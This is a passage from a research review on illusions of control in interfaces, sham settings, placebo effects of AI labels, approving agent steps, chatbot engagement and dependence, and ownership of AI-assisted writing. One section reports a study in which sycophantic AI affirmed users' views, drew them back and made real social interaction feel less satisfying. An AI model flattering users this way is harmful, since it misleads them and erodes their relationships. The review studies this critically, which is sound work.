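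Asking users whether they felt free is therefore a poor test of whether an interface influenced them. But influence alone doesn't make their sense of choice false. Every menu lists its options in some order, which can influence users, but someone who compares the options and accepts the default has still made a choice. Toida recommends judging a design by its purpose and by whether people can see the influence, choose something else and reverse their decision.

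### Settings that do nothing

Interfaces can also contain a software equivalent of the Criss-Cross force, a control that doesn't make the change the user asked for. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018), which shares its title with Langer's paper, studied controls for social media feeds through interviews and an online experiment. One slider supposedly adjusted how popular the posts in a Twitter feed were but actually shuffled them. People were more satisfied with their feed when controls were present, whether or not the controls worked.

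Users also tended to hold themselves responsible when the feed did not match their expectations, even if the control worked at random. If people do the same with chatbots, an analyst who gets a wrong figure may blame her prompt and rewrite it, when she should trust the system less.

Later experiments found a much smaller effect on satisfaction. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy, Vaccaro and colleagues showed 762 people, drawn from a random sample of US households, a Twitter feed with no slider, a working slider or a sham one. The sham slider raised satisfaction only slightly. Follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect.

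Hsu and colleagues also tested four explanations for the effect:

- **Expectations.** People expect the slider to improve the feed and then look for signs that it has.
- **Clicking.** Moving a control and seeing something change is satisfying in itself.
- **Sovereignty.** People like having a control available even if they never touch it.
- **Randomness.** Shuffling brings up more varied posts, so the feed really is better.

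Only people who used a slider became more satisfied, which counts against the sovereignty account. Overall, the results matched the predictions of the expectations account. Comparing slider users with non-users gives weaker evidence than comparing randomly assigned groups, because people who choose to use a slider may differ from those who don't.

If a fake control barely changes how people feel about a feed, adding a few real sliders to a chatbot may not increase overtrust much. But a feed is a low-stakes case, and being satisfied with it is not the same as believing its content is accurate.

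### Being told that an AI is helping

Other experiments misled people about the system's help rather than about their own control. They measured how well people expected to do, not how much control they felt. The best-known ones date from 2022 and 2023.

In the second experiment of *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022), 75 people did one round of 40 word-unscrambling puzzles without help and another in which an AI supposedly read their stress levels through a webcam and adjusted the difficulty, though there was no AI. Before each round, they forecast how many puzzles they would solve.

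| | Forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 21.1 | about 24.3 |
| Sham AI | 24.4 | about 24.5 |

People expected to solve about three more puzzles with the sham AI than without it, but they did no better. Afterwards, they still rated their performance with it more highly. This is a placebo effect, as Kosch and colleagues argue. On average, though, people underestimated how well they would do without the sham AI, so their unfounded confidence in it made their forecasts more accurate.

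In the first experiment, people who believed that an AI was adjusting the puzzles to their errors expected to do better than the control group, but people who heard the webcam story did not reliably expect this. Neither group solved more puzzles.

In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) asked 64 people to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Half read that the AI had improved earlier users' performance, and half read that it was unreliable and had made performance worse. Both groups expected to do better with the AI switched on. They also responded slightly faster with it on (604 ms compared with 611 ms) and were right slightly more often (90.1% of the time compared with 89.4%).

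These differences are tiny. For comparison, practice alone sped people up by 23 ms between the first and second halves of the experiment. It is also uncertain whether expectations caused the gain in speed. Only 27 of the 64 people said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, and they did not gain more than the others, as they should have if expectations were the cause.

A follow-up study with 90 people found that careless reading explained some of the optimism about a supposedly harmful AI. When people had to answer questions about the negative description correctly before continuing, they no longer expected to get more answers right with the AI, but they still expected to be faster and to do better overall.

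Later work has again found that expectations rose, but this time performance did not improve. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse. In one round it was just a mouse, in another an AI supposedly predicted and corrected their movements, and in a third the AI supposedly also used signals from a sensor under their other hand. The researchers staged a setup error to make the story convincing.

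The students clicked on targets of different sizes and distances. The standard measure for this task is throughput, which combines speed and accuracy. A target at distance D with width W has a difficulty of log₂(2D/W) bits, so the difficulty is 4 bits when the distance is eight times the width. Someone who reaches that target in 0.8 seconds has a throughput of 4/0.8 = 5 bits per second.

| | Expected performance (1–7) | Throughput (bits per second) | Missed clicks |
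|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mouse | 3.61 | 5.54 | 9.0% |
| "Predictive AI" | 5.57 | 5.57 | 8.2% |
| "Biosensor AI" | 5.64 | 5.60 | 9.0% |

Expectations rose by about two points on the seven-point scale, but performance and ratings of workload and usability did not measurably change. In interviews, many students still described the predictive mouse as smoother or faster, and none suspected deception. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but it could have missed an effect as small as the one Kloft and colleagues found.

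In these studies, the word "AI" reliably raised people's expectations but had little or no effect on what they did. Von Felten and colleagues cite similar work in which labelling an ordinary statistical model as AI changed how people saw it but not how far they followed its advice.

### Approving what an agent does

The gap between felt and actual control matters more with AI agents, because they carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as email and databases. Many designs let the user approve or refuse each step. Unlike a sham slider, this gives the user some real control, since a refused step doesn't happen, but the control is limited to vetoing single steps.

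Suppose the analyst asks an agent to email every tenant who is more than two months behind on rent. The agent requests permission to open the database, run a search, draft a letter and send 140 emails. When she approves the last step, she controls whether the emails go out but not who is on the list, because the search settled that two steps earlier. If the search wrongly included tenants who had already paid, the final request would look the same. Approval also doesn't let her choose options the agent never proposed, or undo an email once it is sent.

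It is unclear whether approving an agent's steps makes people feel too much control or too little. Spectators of a forced card trick overlook the magician's influence, which suggests that a user could mistake the agent's plan for her own. But in Berberian and colleagues' flight simulator, people felt less agency when the computer chose the heading and they only pressed the button to engage it. One difference is that a magician hides his influence, while an agent's is obvious. A user may therefore feel little agency as she clicks, but still judge afterwards that she supervised the work, because she approved every step.

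Records of a user's clicks would not show whether she supervised an agent well. If an agent makes 200 requests, 4 of them harmful, one user might reject the 4 harmful requests while another rejects 4 harmless ones. Both approve 98% of the requests, but only the first user stops the harmful ones. To measure how well users supervise, an experimenter would have to plant faulty requests and count how many of them users approve, as with overreliance on a chatbot's answers.

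Careful approval also takes time. Reading 200 requests at 30 seconds each takes 100 minutes. A user who spends 2 seconds on each finishes in less than 7 minutes, but is probably only glancing at them. A user who lets the agent run and interrupts when something looks wrong might have more control than one who approves everything at a glance, if she is watching and the steps can be undone. For the arrears emails, one careful look at the list of recipients would protect tenants better than four quick approvals.

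### When the mistake does harm

Some false controls are harmless. Smithsonian Magazine reports that New York City deactivated its pedestrian crossing buttons long ago and that many office thermostats probably do nothing. Pressing a deactivated crossing button does almost no harm, since the lights will change anyway and pedestrians still have to look before crossing.

Feeling more control than one has can help. In two laboratory experiments, Studer, Geniole and colleagues (2020, *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*) induced an illusion of control by making good outcomes more frequent. This made people persist longer when rewards dwindled or an opponent was stronger. Someone learning to use a difficult tool might benefit in the same way. Underestimating control also has drawbacks, because people who think their instructions make no difference have little reason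 to improve them.

The illusion of control does harm when people rely on it instead of a real safeguard. Hsu and colleagues cite a Facebook setting that appeared to limit data sharing to friends, while Facebook still passed the data to outside apps those friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. Users who trusted the setting saw no reason to withhold their information, the only precaution that would have worked.

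The analyst's equivalent precaution is to check the figures. If she still checks them, it does no harm that she enjoys setting the tone and mistakenly believes this improves accuracy. But if she skips the check because she believes her instructions made it unnecessary, the wrong figure reaches her director.

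## How interactivity affects engagement

People who feel in charge of a chatbot may become absorbed in working with it. This could make them more careful with its output, because they are paying attention, or less careful, because steering the chatbot takes attention away from checking. Whether a more interactive system is more engaging, and whether engagement is good for people, depends on what counts as engagement, though designers often assume both.

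### Reports, logs and benefits

Researchers can measure engagement by asking people how engaged they felt or by counting logged minutes, turns and return visits. Neither measure shows whether the person benefited, for example by writing a better report, learning something or feeling less lonely.

People's reports of how much they use an AI system can differ from their usage logs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. At a follow-up two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group reported spending less time with AI than the one-day group. But the logs that 326 participants shared showed no reliable difference in messages, sessions or minutes. Fewer people shared logs than answered the questionnaire, so the logs could have missed a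 modest drop.

Some behavioural measures can also track benefit better than others. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) followed users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, for four weeks. The number of days, sessions and minutes of use predicted improvement more consistently than the number of messages. These links were weak, each accounting for less than 1.2% of the variation in outcomes. Users also chose how often to return, so feeling better may have led them to use Ash more.

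### Three kinds of interactivity

S. Shyam Sundar's theory of interactive media effects explains how interface features change what people think and feel. *Toward a Theory of Interactive Media Effects (TIME)* starts with the *affordance*, a feature that offers people a possible action. Sundar distinguishes three kinds of interactivity by what the user can act on.

| Interactivity of the | What it means | Example in a chatbot | Why it should engage people |
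|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | More ways to act | Speaking, dragging a slider, zooming into a chart | It brings in more of the senses |
| Message | Replies that depend on what the user said before | A second draft that keeps to the first instructions | It feels like a dialogue |
| Source | The user becomes an originator of content | Writing the system's standing instructions | It gives the user a sense of agency |

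A system can have one kind of interactivity without the others. A voice assistant may offer a rich way to interact but retain no record of what the user said a minute ago, while a plain text box can produce replies that closely follow from everything the user has typed.

AI complicates interactivity of the source because the system is also a source of content, so *Rise of Machine Agency* (2020) extends the theory to AI. In *AI agency vs. human agency*, Kang and Lou used the extended theory to interpret interviews with 25 TikTok users. Most were happy to let the app's algorithm choose videos for them, but they also tried to train it to match their interests more closely. AI editing tools made it easier for them to create their own videos. Kang and Lou conclude that this collaboration between users and AI shapes engagement with the app, although interviews cannot measure how large the effect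 is.

### Cues and actions

In the extended theory, a feature can affect people in two ways. On the *cue route*, merely noticing the feature triggers a quick judgement based on a stereotype or rule of thumb, such as "machines are accurate". On the *action route*, what happens when people use the feature affects them. Kang and Lou note that, according to the theory, effects from the action route should last longer.

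*Theoretical Importance of Contingency in Human-Computer Interaction*, by Sundar, Bellur and colleagues, describes an experiment by Thorson and Rodgers that illustrates the cue route. Some readers of a political candidate's blog saw a link for posting feedback. The presence of the link alone improved their opinion of the candidate and made them more willing to vote for that person. The word "AI" probably acted as a cue in von Felten and colleagues' mouse experiment, where it raised expectations of an ordinary mouse. Hsu and colleagues' sham sliders fit the action route better, because only people who moved a slider became more satisfied with their feed.

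Whether a settings panel works as a cue or through action matters for overtrust. If it works as a cue, it could raise the housing analyst's trust even if she never opens it. If it works through action, its effect should depend on what she does and what she sees happen. Using the controls might even lower her trust in the chatbot, because she could find out that they don't affect the figures.

### Replies that depend on what came before

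The main idea in message interactivity is *contingency*, the degree to which a system's output depends on the user's earlier inputs. A reactive system responds only to the latest input. Suppose the analyst asks for a report on arrears in the north of the city, then asks for a shorter version, then asks which case studies to include. A reactive chatbot might suggest any good case studies, while a fully contingent one would suggest cases from the north that fit the shorter report.

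Sundar and colleagues published the classic test of how interactivity affects engagement in 2016. They built a film website called MovieHub and asked 110 participants, recruited from undergraduate classes, to find two films for a classics night. One version of the site showed no record of the user's activity, one listed the last two items the user had browsed or searched for, and one listed all such items. Two more versions added a live chat to the full history, one with "Alex, a movie assistant" and the other with "Alex the robot". The same person typed the replies in both chats, without knowing which description the participant had read.

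Participants then rated the site on scales from 1 to 9.

| Version of the site | Felt interactive | Felt contingent | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 3.49 | 4.92 | 4.32 |
| Two latest items | 3.63 | 4.52 | 4.97 |
| Full history | 4.95 | 6.23 | 5.83 |
| Full history and "robot" chat | 6.82 | 6.19 | 5.21 |
| Full history and "human" chat | 6.72 | 6.36 | 5.97 |

People felt more absorbed when the site showed the full history of their earlier steps than when it showed none, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Adding a chat made the site feel much more interactive, but not reliably more contingent or absorbing. The history panel reminded users of their earlier steps and let them go back to them, but it did not change how the search worked. People can therefore feel that a system is responding to them more closely even when its answers don't fit what they want any better.

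Unlike the participants' ratings, time on the site (p = .62) and number of searches (p = .08) did not differ reliably between versions. Sundar and colleagues conclude that engagement comes from perceived contingency and not from the amount of interaction. The null results are less secure than the ratings, because the reported statistics imply that the logs covered only about half of the participants.

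Their mediation analysis supports a path from the site's features to perceived contingency, then absorption, then liking the site. But they measured all three reactions in one questionnaire at the end, so people who simply enjoyed the site could have given high scores on all of them. In a second experiment, *Talking health with a machine* (2016), 172 people used an online tool that answered health questions. Interactive messages again had a positive effect through perceived contingency, this time on health attitudes and intentions. An informal tone also made people feel less at risk of health problems, so the style of a conversation can change what people believe about its subject.

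More contingency does not always help. *Reactivity vs. interactivity* concludes that a reactive website is sometimes more effective than a fully interactive one. Lew, Walther and colleagues, in *Interactivity in online chat*, found that replies which did not follow from the conversation had harmful effects, including on an organisation's relations with its customers. These results may mean that people notice contingency mainly when it is missing.

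Today's chatbots already base their replies on what the user has said in a conversation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether access to earlier conversations adds anything. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults chatted with an AI model every weekday. The model could access previous chats for some participants but not others. This access made no measurable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found the model.

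### Essays, chats, games and avatars

If interactivity is engaging, a conversation should hold people's attention better than a page of text with the same content. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 43 people the same five arguments for either recycling or public transport, each with a supporting fact. Fourteen read an essay, 14 talked to a chatbot, and 15 played a text-based game in which the facts came up in a story. A day later, the participants took a quiz on the facts.

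| | Essay | Chatbot | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement (1–5) | 3.64 | 4.14 | 4.00 |
| Trust in the information (1–5) | 3.50 | 3.64 | 3.27 |
| Feeling of having learned (1–5) | 4.07 | 4.29 | 3.30 |
| Quiz score (out of 5) | 2.07 | 2.93 | 2.60 |

Of these four measures, only the feeling of having learned differed reliably, with chatbot users scoring higher than game players. Engagement and trust were also highest with the chatbot, but the groups were so small that this could be due to chance. Game players felt they had learned less than essay readers but remembered more on the quiz. The quiz differences were not reliable either, so this pattern needs a larger test. The chatbot did change how much people cared about the topic, with 79% of its users saying it had become more important to them, compared with 29% of essay readers and 14% of game players.

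No format clearly raised trust, so Alavi and colleagues searched the chat and game logs for behavior that correlated with it. People who took longer to reply trusted the information more, with a correlation of 0.40 on a scale from −1 to 1. These people also tended to write longer messages, so the delay probably reflects time spent composing them. But chatbot users took longer to reply than game players (68 seconds compared with 49) and had higher average trust, so the correlation may only reflect the difference between the two formats.

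Chatbot users who wrote longer messages reported less engagement (a correlation of −0.66) and less enjoyment (−0.70), which is surprising if writing more means being more involved. When chatbot users and game players were combined, longer messages went with a stronger feeling of having learned (0.50). This too could be due to the format, since chatbot users wrote about 22 words per message, while game players wrote about 3 and often just picked a numbered option. None of these correlations remained significant after Alavi and colleagues corrected for the many pairs of measures they tested. The finding about long messages also comes from only about a dozen people, so it is a lead for further research.

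People were not clearly more engaged when an AI had a voice or an animated face than when they typed to it. In *Future You*, Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) split 92 participants into four groups of 23. Three groups talked for about seven to ten minutes with an AI version of themselves 30 years older, built from their own account of their life and hopes. One of these groups typed, one spoke to a clone of their own voice, and one spoke to an animated, aged portrait with that voice. The control group talked to a neutral voice with a neutral face.

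Neither reported engagement (p = .257) nor trust (p = .711) differed significantly between the four groups. With 23 people in each group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large. A huge advantage for avatars is therefore unlikely, but the experiment does not rule out a moderate one.

All three versions of the future self made people feel more connected to their future than the control did, although engagement did not differ measurably between the groups. People who felt more engaged also benefited more (a correlation of 0.32), and Albrecht and colleagues infer that a compelling conversation matters more than its form. The causation may run the other way, since people who felt the conversation had helped them could have rated it as more engaging afterwards.

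### Regular use and dependence

A single session cannot show whether engagement lasts or turns into dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use *emotional dependence* to mean feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

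People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up more dependent on it, lonelier and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to chat beyond the daily minimum, so some may have chatted more because they were becoming lonelier for other reasons. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not show whether four weeks of use changed people overall.

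The comparison of voice and text is harder to interpret than random assignment would suggest. At equal daily use, people in both voice groups were less dependent than people in the text group. But the voices led people to chat for longer, 5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one, compared with 4.4 for text. Comparing people at equal daily use leaves out any effect the voices had on dependence by making people chat for longer. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it, but the researchers measured trust only at the end, so it could be either a cause or a result of dependence.

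Kirk and colleagues' trial gives stronger evidence about design because they randomly varied how much the AI behaved like a friend. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer and more personal or colder and more formal, and participants rated it after each chat on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, participants found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because they found the warmer versions less engaging than at first and the colder ones more engaging.

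Attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people with a warmer model were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over time. Kirk and colleagues describe this pattern as wanting a thing more while liking it less. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

The same trial also measured reliance on the model, including whether people acted on its advice. People who used a warmer model scored 2.7 points higher, although they did not find it more helpful. The measure did not separate good advice from bad, so the higher scores do not show overreliance. The topic of conversation had a larger effect than the model's warmth. People who discussed emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed politics.

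Personal topics also seem to affect whom people want to talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 28-day study of 981 people, apparently the same trial as Fang and colleagues'. Daily chats shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. Yet in Fang and colleagues' analysis, people assigned to personal topics were less emotionally dependent than those who could talk about anything. Someone can come to prefer an AI for certain conversations without being distressed when it is unavailable.

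In experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them one or the other. Talking to an AI for five minutes made people more willing to choose one in future, even if they had originally wanted a human. But only people who had originally chosen an AI rated its support above a human's.

Flattery may also draw people back. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied AI that readily affirms its users' views. After three weeks, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. When offered a choice of styles, most people preferred the flattering one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice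 was better.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, two weeks without AI assistants reduced loneliness by about 0.1 standard deviations compared with one day without them. At the follow-up, people who had taken the longer break also felt more competent and more autonomous. Their problematic use was slightly lower than the other group's, but the difference was not significant (p = .079). Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, and some said that during the break they had turned to friends or colleagues with questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. How much a person used AI each day did not predict how much their loneliness fell, but how long they had had a ChatGPT account did.

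Regular use can also benefit people. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish. Participants used the app about 3.5 days a week, although the trial required only two, and their sense of belonging improved compared with the control group's. But *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a longer study, links sustained companionship use to lower wellbeing among users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. That study did not assign anyone to use the app, and only 439 of the 1,182 people surveyed answered again about a year later.

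These trials show that a chatbot's manner and the topic of conversation can change how attached people become. They don't show that spending more time with a chatbot causes dependence, because none of them compared dependence between people randomly assigned to heavier and lighter daily use.

### When effort absorbs people and when it tires them

Interactive systems require people to do more, and according to the theory, some of that effort should deepen their involvement. Sundar and colleagues argue that when a system responds to users' actions, users keep connecting new information with what they have already read. This kind of thinking would help the analyst notice that a figure on page two contradicts one on page one.

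But interactive features also create work unrelated to the content. Sundar and colleagues describe a website that put the same material on one long page or behind one or two layers of links. The layers made the site feel more interactive but gave people more to click through. The researchers note that this kind of interactivity improves people's attitudes to a site only when designers keep it easy to navigate.

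It is hard to tell from a log whether users spent effort on the content or on operating the system. An 80-word message counts as one long message whether the analyst is weighing two explanations for rising arrears or explaining for the third time that the tables need headings. This could explain why Alavi and colleagues' chatbot users reported less engagement when they wrote more. Composing long messages may have tired them, or they may have written at length because the conversation was going badly.

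Alavi and colleagues suggest that designers should favour short, frequent exchanges, partly because chatbot users who took more turns reported more motivation to act. That correlation was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A better experiment would randomly assign people to write short or long messages to the same chatbot, and separately vary whether the chatbot misunderstood them. If long messages are tiring in themselves, they should lower engagement even when the chatbot understands everything.

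Tiring work may still make people feel that the result is theirs. Pierce and colleagues describe effort as one route to feeling ownership, and their account does not require the work to be enjoyable. An analyst who spends an irritating hour correcting a chatbot could report little engagement and still feel strongly that the finished document is hers.

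## How work made with AI comes to feel like one's own

An AI writing assistant can weaken all three routes to ownership that Pierce and colleagues describe: control, close knowledge, and the investment of time and effort. Researchers have tested the effect on ownership mostly with short texts such as postcards, stories and cover letters. They have also built interfaces meant to restore some of the lost ownership.

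### The ghostwriter effect

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments from 2022. In the first, 30 people each produced four postcards from an imagined trip to New York and posted them on a website. They wrote one postcard themselves, and the language model GPT-3 wrote the others. People could change up to 30 words of GPT-3's text, choose among three versions, or take the only version offered.

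Participants then rated whom each text should belong to, from −50 ("me") to +50 ("AI"). They rated the postcard they had written as much more their own than the other three, whose ratings did not differ reliably from one another. Picking a version or changing a few words therefore did little to increase ownership, although an experiment with 30 people could have missed a modest effect.

Most people still signed the postcards that the AI wrote. The upload form had an empty box for the author, and only six or seven of the 30 people mentioned the AI there, depending on the method. Draxler and colleagues call this the *AI ghostwriter effect*: people do not feel that they own a text the AI wrote, but they do not credit the AI either. Seventeen of the 30 said that labels on such texts should not be compulsory. Some regarded the AI as just a tool, and one feared that friends would be offended to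 learn that the sender hadn't made the effort to write.

The effect depends a good deal on how a form asks about authorship. In the second experiment, 96 people received two ready-made postcards, one supposedly by an AI and one supposedly by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, though GPT-3 had written both. People chose the authors from a menu that included the AI instead of filling in an empty box, and 71 of the 96 (74%) credited the AI. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but people filling in an empty box are likely to think of a person's name, and seeing the AI on a menu reminds them that they can name it. People's feeling of ownership only weakly predicted whether they gave credit (a correlation of 0.24).

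People credited Sasha slightly more often, in 79 cases out of 96. Draxler and colleagues conclude that people more readily leave an AI uncredited than a human, but their statistics don't fit these counts. They report a test value of 31.9, but a difference of eight people within the same group of 96 cannot produce a value above 8. Participants also felt slightly more ownership when they thought an AI had written the postcard than when they thought Sasha had (d = 0.21).

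The first experiment also tested whether people feel more ownership of a text when the AI imitates their style. Half the participants used a model trained on samples of their own writing. The other half believed they were using such a model but received stock texts. The trained model's postcards were measurably closer to people's own writing, but the sense of ownership did not differ between the groups. With 15 people in each group, the data favoured "no difference" by a factor of only 2.4, which is weak evidence.

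### Control over the words

In the same experiment, people felt most in control when they wrote the postcard themselves, less when they edited the AI's draft, and least when they chose between AI versions or accepted the only one offered. Among people using the same method, those who rated their control 10 points higher tended to rate their ownership about 2 points higher. This relationship is modest and could partly reflect general attitudes, since people who see AI as a tool may feel more of both.

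Controls that do nothing can also make writers feel in control. Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, interviewed 18 writers after each had spent 15 minutes with one of three AI assistants. The assistants worked almost identically, but one looked like a chat partner, one like a magic quill and one like a tool. The tool had menus for tone and style and sliders for creativity and verbosity, none of which affected the text. Five of the six people who used these controls still treated them as important points of control.

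The study's title comes from one of those five, a novelist. He recalled a 1950s pancake mix whose makers told buyers to add an egg, which the mix did not need, so that the result would feel homemade. A sham slider could likewise make users feel that the text is their own. The novelist felt in control of the assistant, but he felt that he could claim no ownership of the finished text because its style was so unlike his own.

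Who starts the text seems to matter more. Sharma and Mehler (2025), in *Whodunit?*, ran an experiment with 60 people and two kinds of writing, a professional email and a creative story. Either the person started the text and the AI refined it, or the AI produced the first draft. People felt more ownership when they had started the text themselves, and often felt more creative and confident. Their acceptance of the technology did not vary with the task or with who started the text, so in this experiment a stronger sense of ownership did not come with a better opinion of the tool.

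*Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024) summarises a similar result from an experiment by Li and colleagues, in which people felt less ownership when the AI was the main writer than when it was the editor. Neither result shows that writing first matters in itself, because whoever writes the first draft usually also writes most of the words. An experimenter could separate order from amount by having the person write exactly half of every text and varying only whether the person or the AI wrote first.

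### Investing thought in a prompt

A long prompt takes more thought than a short one and gives the writer more control over the result. Joshi and Vogel tested how much ownership people gain from writing a long prompt. In their first experiment, 32 people produced four stories of 150 to 200 words, each about three given nouns. They wrote one story alone. For each of the other three, they wrote a prompt of a fixed length, and GPT-3.5 Turbo turned it into a story. The ownership score is the average of ratings for personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection.

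| | 3-word prompt | 50–100 words | 150–200 words | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership (1–7) | 1.96 | 3.95 | 4.65 | 6.31 |
| Words the person wrote | 3 | 68 | 161 | 172 |
| Minutes spent | 5.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 1.31 | 2.78 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Effort (1–7) | 1.56 | 3.44 | 3.94 | 4.41 |
| Match between the person's text and the story (0–100) | 3 | 36 | 46 | 100 |

People's sense of ownership rose with each increase in prompt length. It also correlated strongly with mental demand (0.66), effort (0.67) and the match between prompt and story (0.75), and less strongly with time spent (0.44). Of the 64 longer prompts, 27 contained only plot, 33 mixed plot with instructions and 4 contained only instructions, so most people were in effect writing part of the story.

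The last two columns help separate the effect of investment from that of control. People who wrote the longest prompts wrote nearly as many words and took nearly as long as they did when writing alone, and they did not report reliably less mental demand or effort. Yet their ownership scores were 1.66 points lower. Since they invested about as much, the remaining gap probably comes from losing control of the wording. One participant in a follow-up experiment complained that when you supply an entire story, the AI is "just washing away your work".

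That follow-up, with 34 new people, raised the minimum prompt length to 175 and then 200 words. Ownership stayed at about 4.6, compared with 6.19 for writing alone, and the stories became no more similar to the prompts. The correlations with effort and mental demand weakened to at most 0.42. Some weakening was to be expected, because all the prompts were now long and differed less in how much work they took. Joshi and Vogel think the plateau might disappear as models improve or as users get finer control over them. But when they gave the same prompts to the newer GPT-4 Turbo, its stories were about as close to the prompts as the earlier model's.

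### Making short prompts cost more

Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, tested interfaces that accept short prompts but make them tedious to send, since few people would put up with a chatbot that refuses prompts under 150 words. A gauge below the text box fills as the user types and is full at 150 words. Users who write less have to fill the rest by holding down the submit button for up to 60 seconds in one version, or by moving a small slider up and down as many as 225 times in the other.

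Twenty-nine people wrote one story prompt with each version and one with a normal button. Another 30 did the same, but whenever they stopped typing for a second, an AI showed them a question about the story, such as how the relationship between the characters affected it. The table gives medians, and all ratings run from 0 to 100.

| | Normal button | Hold the button | Move the slider |
|---|---|---|---|
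| **Without AI questions** | | | |
| Words in the prompt | 15 | 35 | 49 |
| Ownership | 28 | 41 | 48 |
| Mental demand | 4 | 15 | 16 |
| Effort | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| **With AI questions** | | | |
| Words in the prompt | 19 | 155 | 151 |
| Ownership | 40 | 59 | 49 |
| Mental demand | 10 | 36 | 31 |
| Effort | 10 | 50 | 45 |

People wrote longer prompts and felt more ownership with either technique than with the normal button. But everyone used the normal button first, so some of the increase could come from practice or from growing to like the task. Joshi and Vogel chose this order because they feared that people who had seen the gauge would keep writing long prompts without it.

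Prompt length was not closely tied to ownership in either group, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.37. The correlations were stronger for mental demand (0.50 and 0.62) and effort (0.42 and 0.50). Joshi and Vogel infer that the work mattered more than the number of words. However, the comparison is somewhat biased toward that conclusion, because people rated their ownership, effort and mental demand on the same questionnaire, while a computer counted the words. A tendency to give high ratings in general would strengthen ownership's correlations with effort and mental demand, but not with prompt length.

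The AI's questions added more than 100 words to the typical prompt in the two effortful versions, but ownership was not reliably higher than in the group without questions. Ownership may have reached its plateau, or people may have felt less attached to ideas that an AI had prompted. The questions may also have increased ownership without the study detecting it. In the button-holding version, median ownership was 59 with questions and 41 without them, a difference that a comparison between two separate groups of about 30 people could easily miss.

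### Comments attached to a passage

Knowing a text closely is one way writers come to feel it is their own, and the one they can most easily skip by pasting in an AI's answer. AnchoredAI, an add-in for Microsoft Word, makes it harder to skip by attaching each AI comment to the words it concerns. In *AnchoredAI*, Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025) compared the add-in with an ordinary chat panel. Twenty-two students each revised four essays, two with each interface, spending eight minutes on each essay. With each interface, they worked on grammar and style in one essay and on argument and structure in the other.

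When fixing grammar and style with the chat panel, students pasted an average of 199 words at a time and changed 22.5% of the essay. With the comments, they pasted 35 words at a time and changed 6.8%. In the task on argument and structure, they again pasted less with the comments, but the share of the essay they changed did not differ reliably between the two.

| Average rating | Chat | Comments |
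|---|---|---|
| "I am the main contributor" to the content | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| I made substantial contributions | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| I felt in control of the revision | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| My name should appear as the reviewer | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 51.8 | 80.7 |
| Effort (0–100) | 41.4 | 73.0 |

These are large gains in ownership, but they required much more effort. Frustration did not rise, and several students described the extra thought as a good thing. One student had read over the revised essay in the chat panel and pasted in the whole thing, but said that the comments came a little at a time and required real thought about which changes to apply.

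It is less clear that attaching the comments to passages made the difference. The chat panel's answers were about 300 words long and often included rewritten text ready to paste, while the comments averaged 29 words. A chat panel that gave short advice and no rewritten text might have done as well. The students were also revising other people's essays, so the ratings reflect their sense of ownership over a revision more than over a piece of writing.

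Lou and colleagues suggest that anchored comments can reduce overreliance. The fact that students pasted less is consistent with this, but the experiment did not measure how many wrong suggestions they accepted. A student could consider each of 15 comments and still accept the two that were wrong.

### Records of who wrote what

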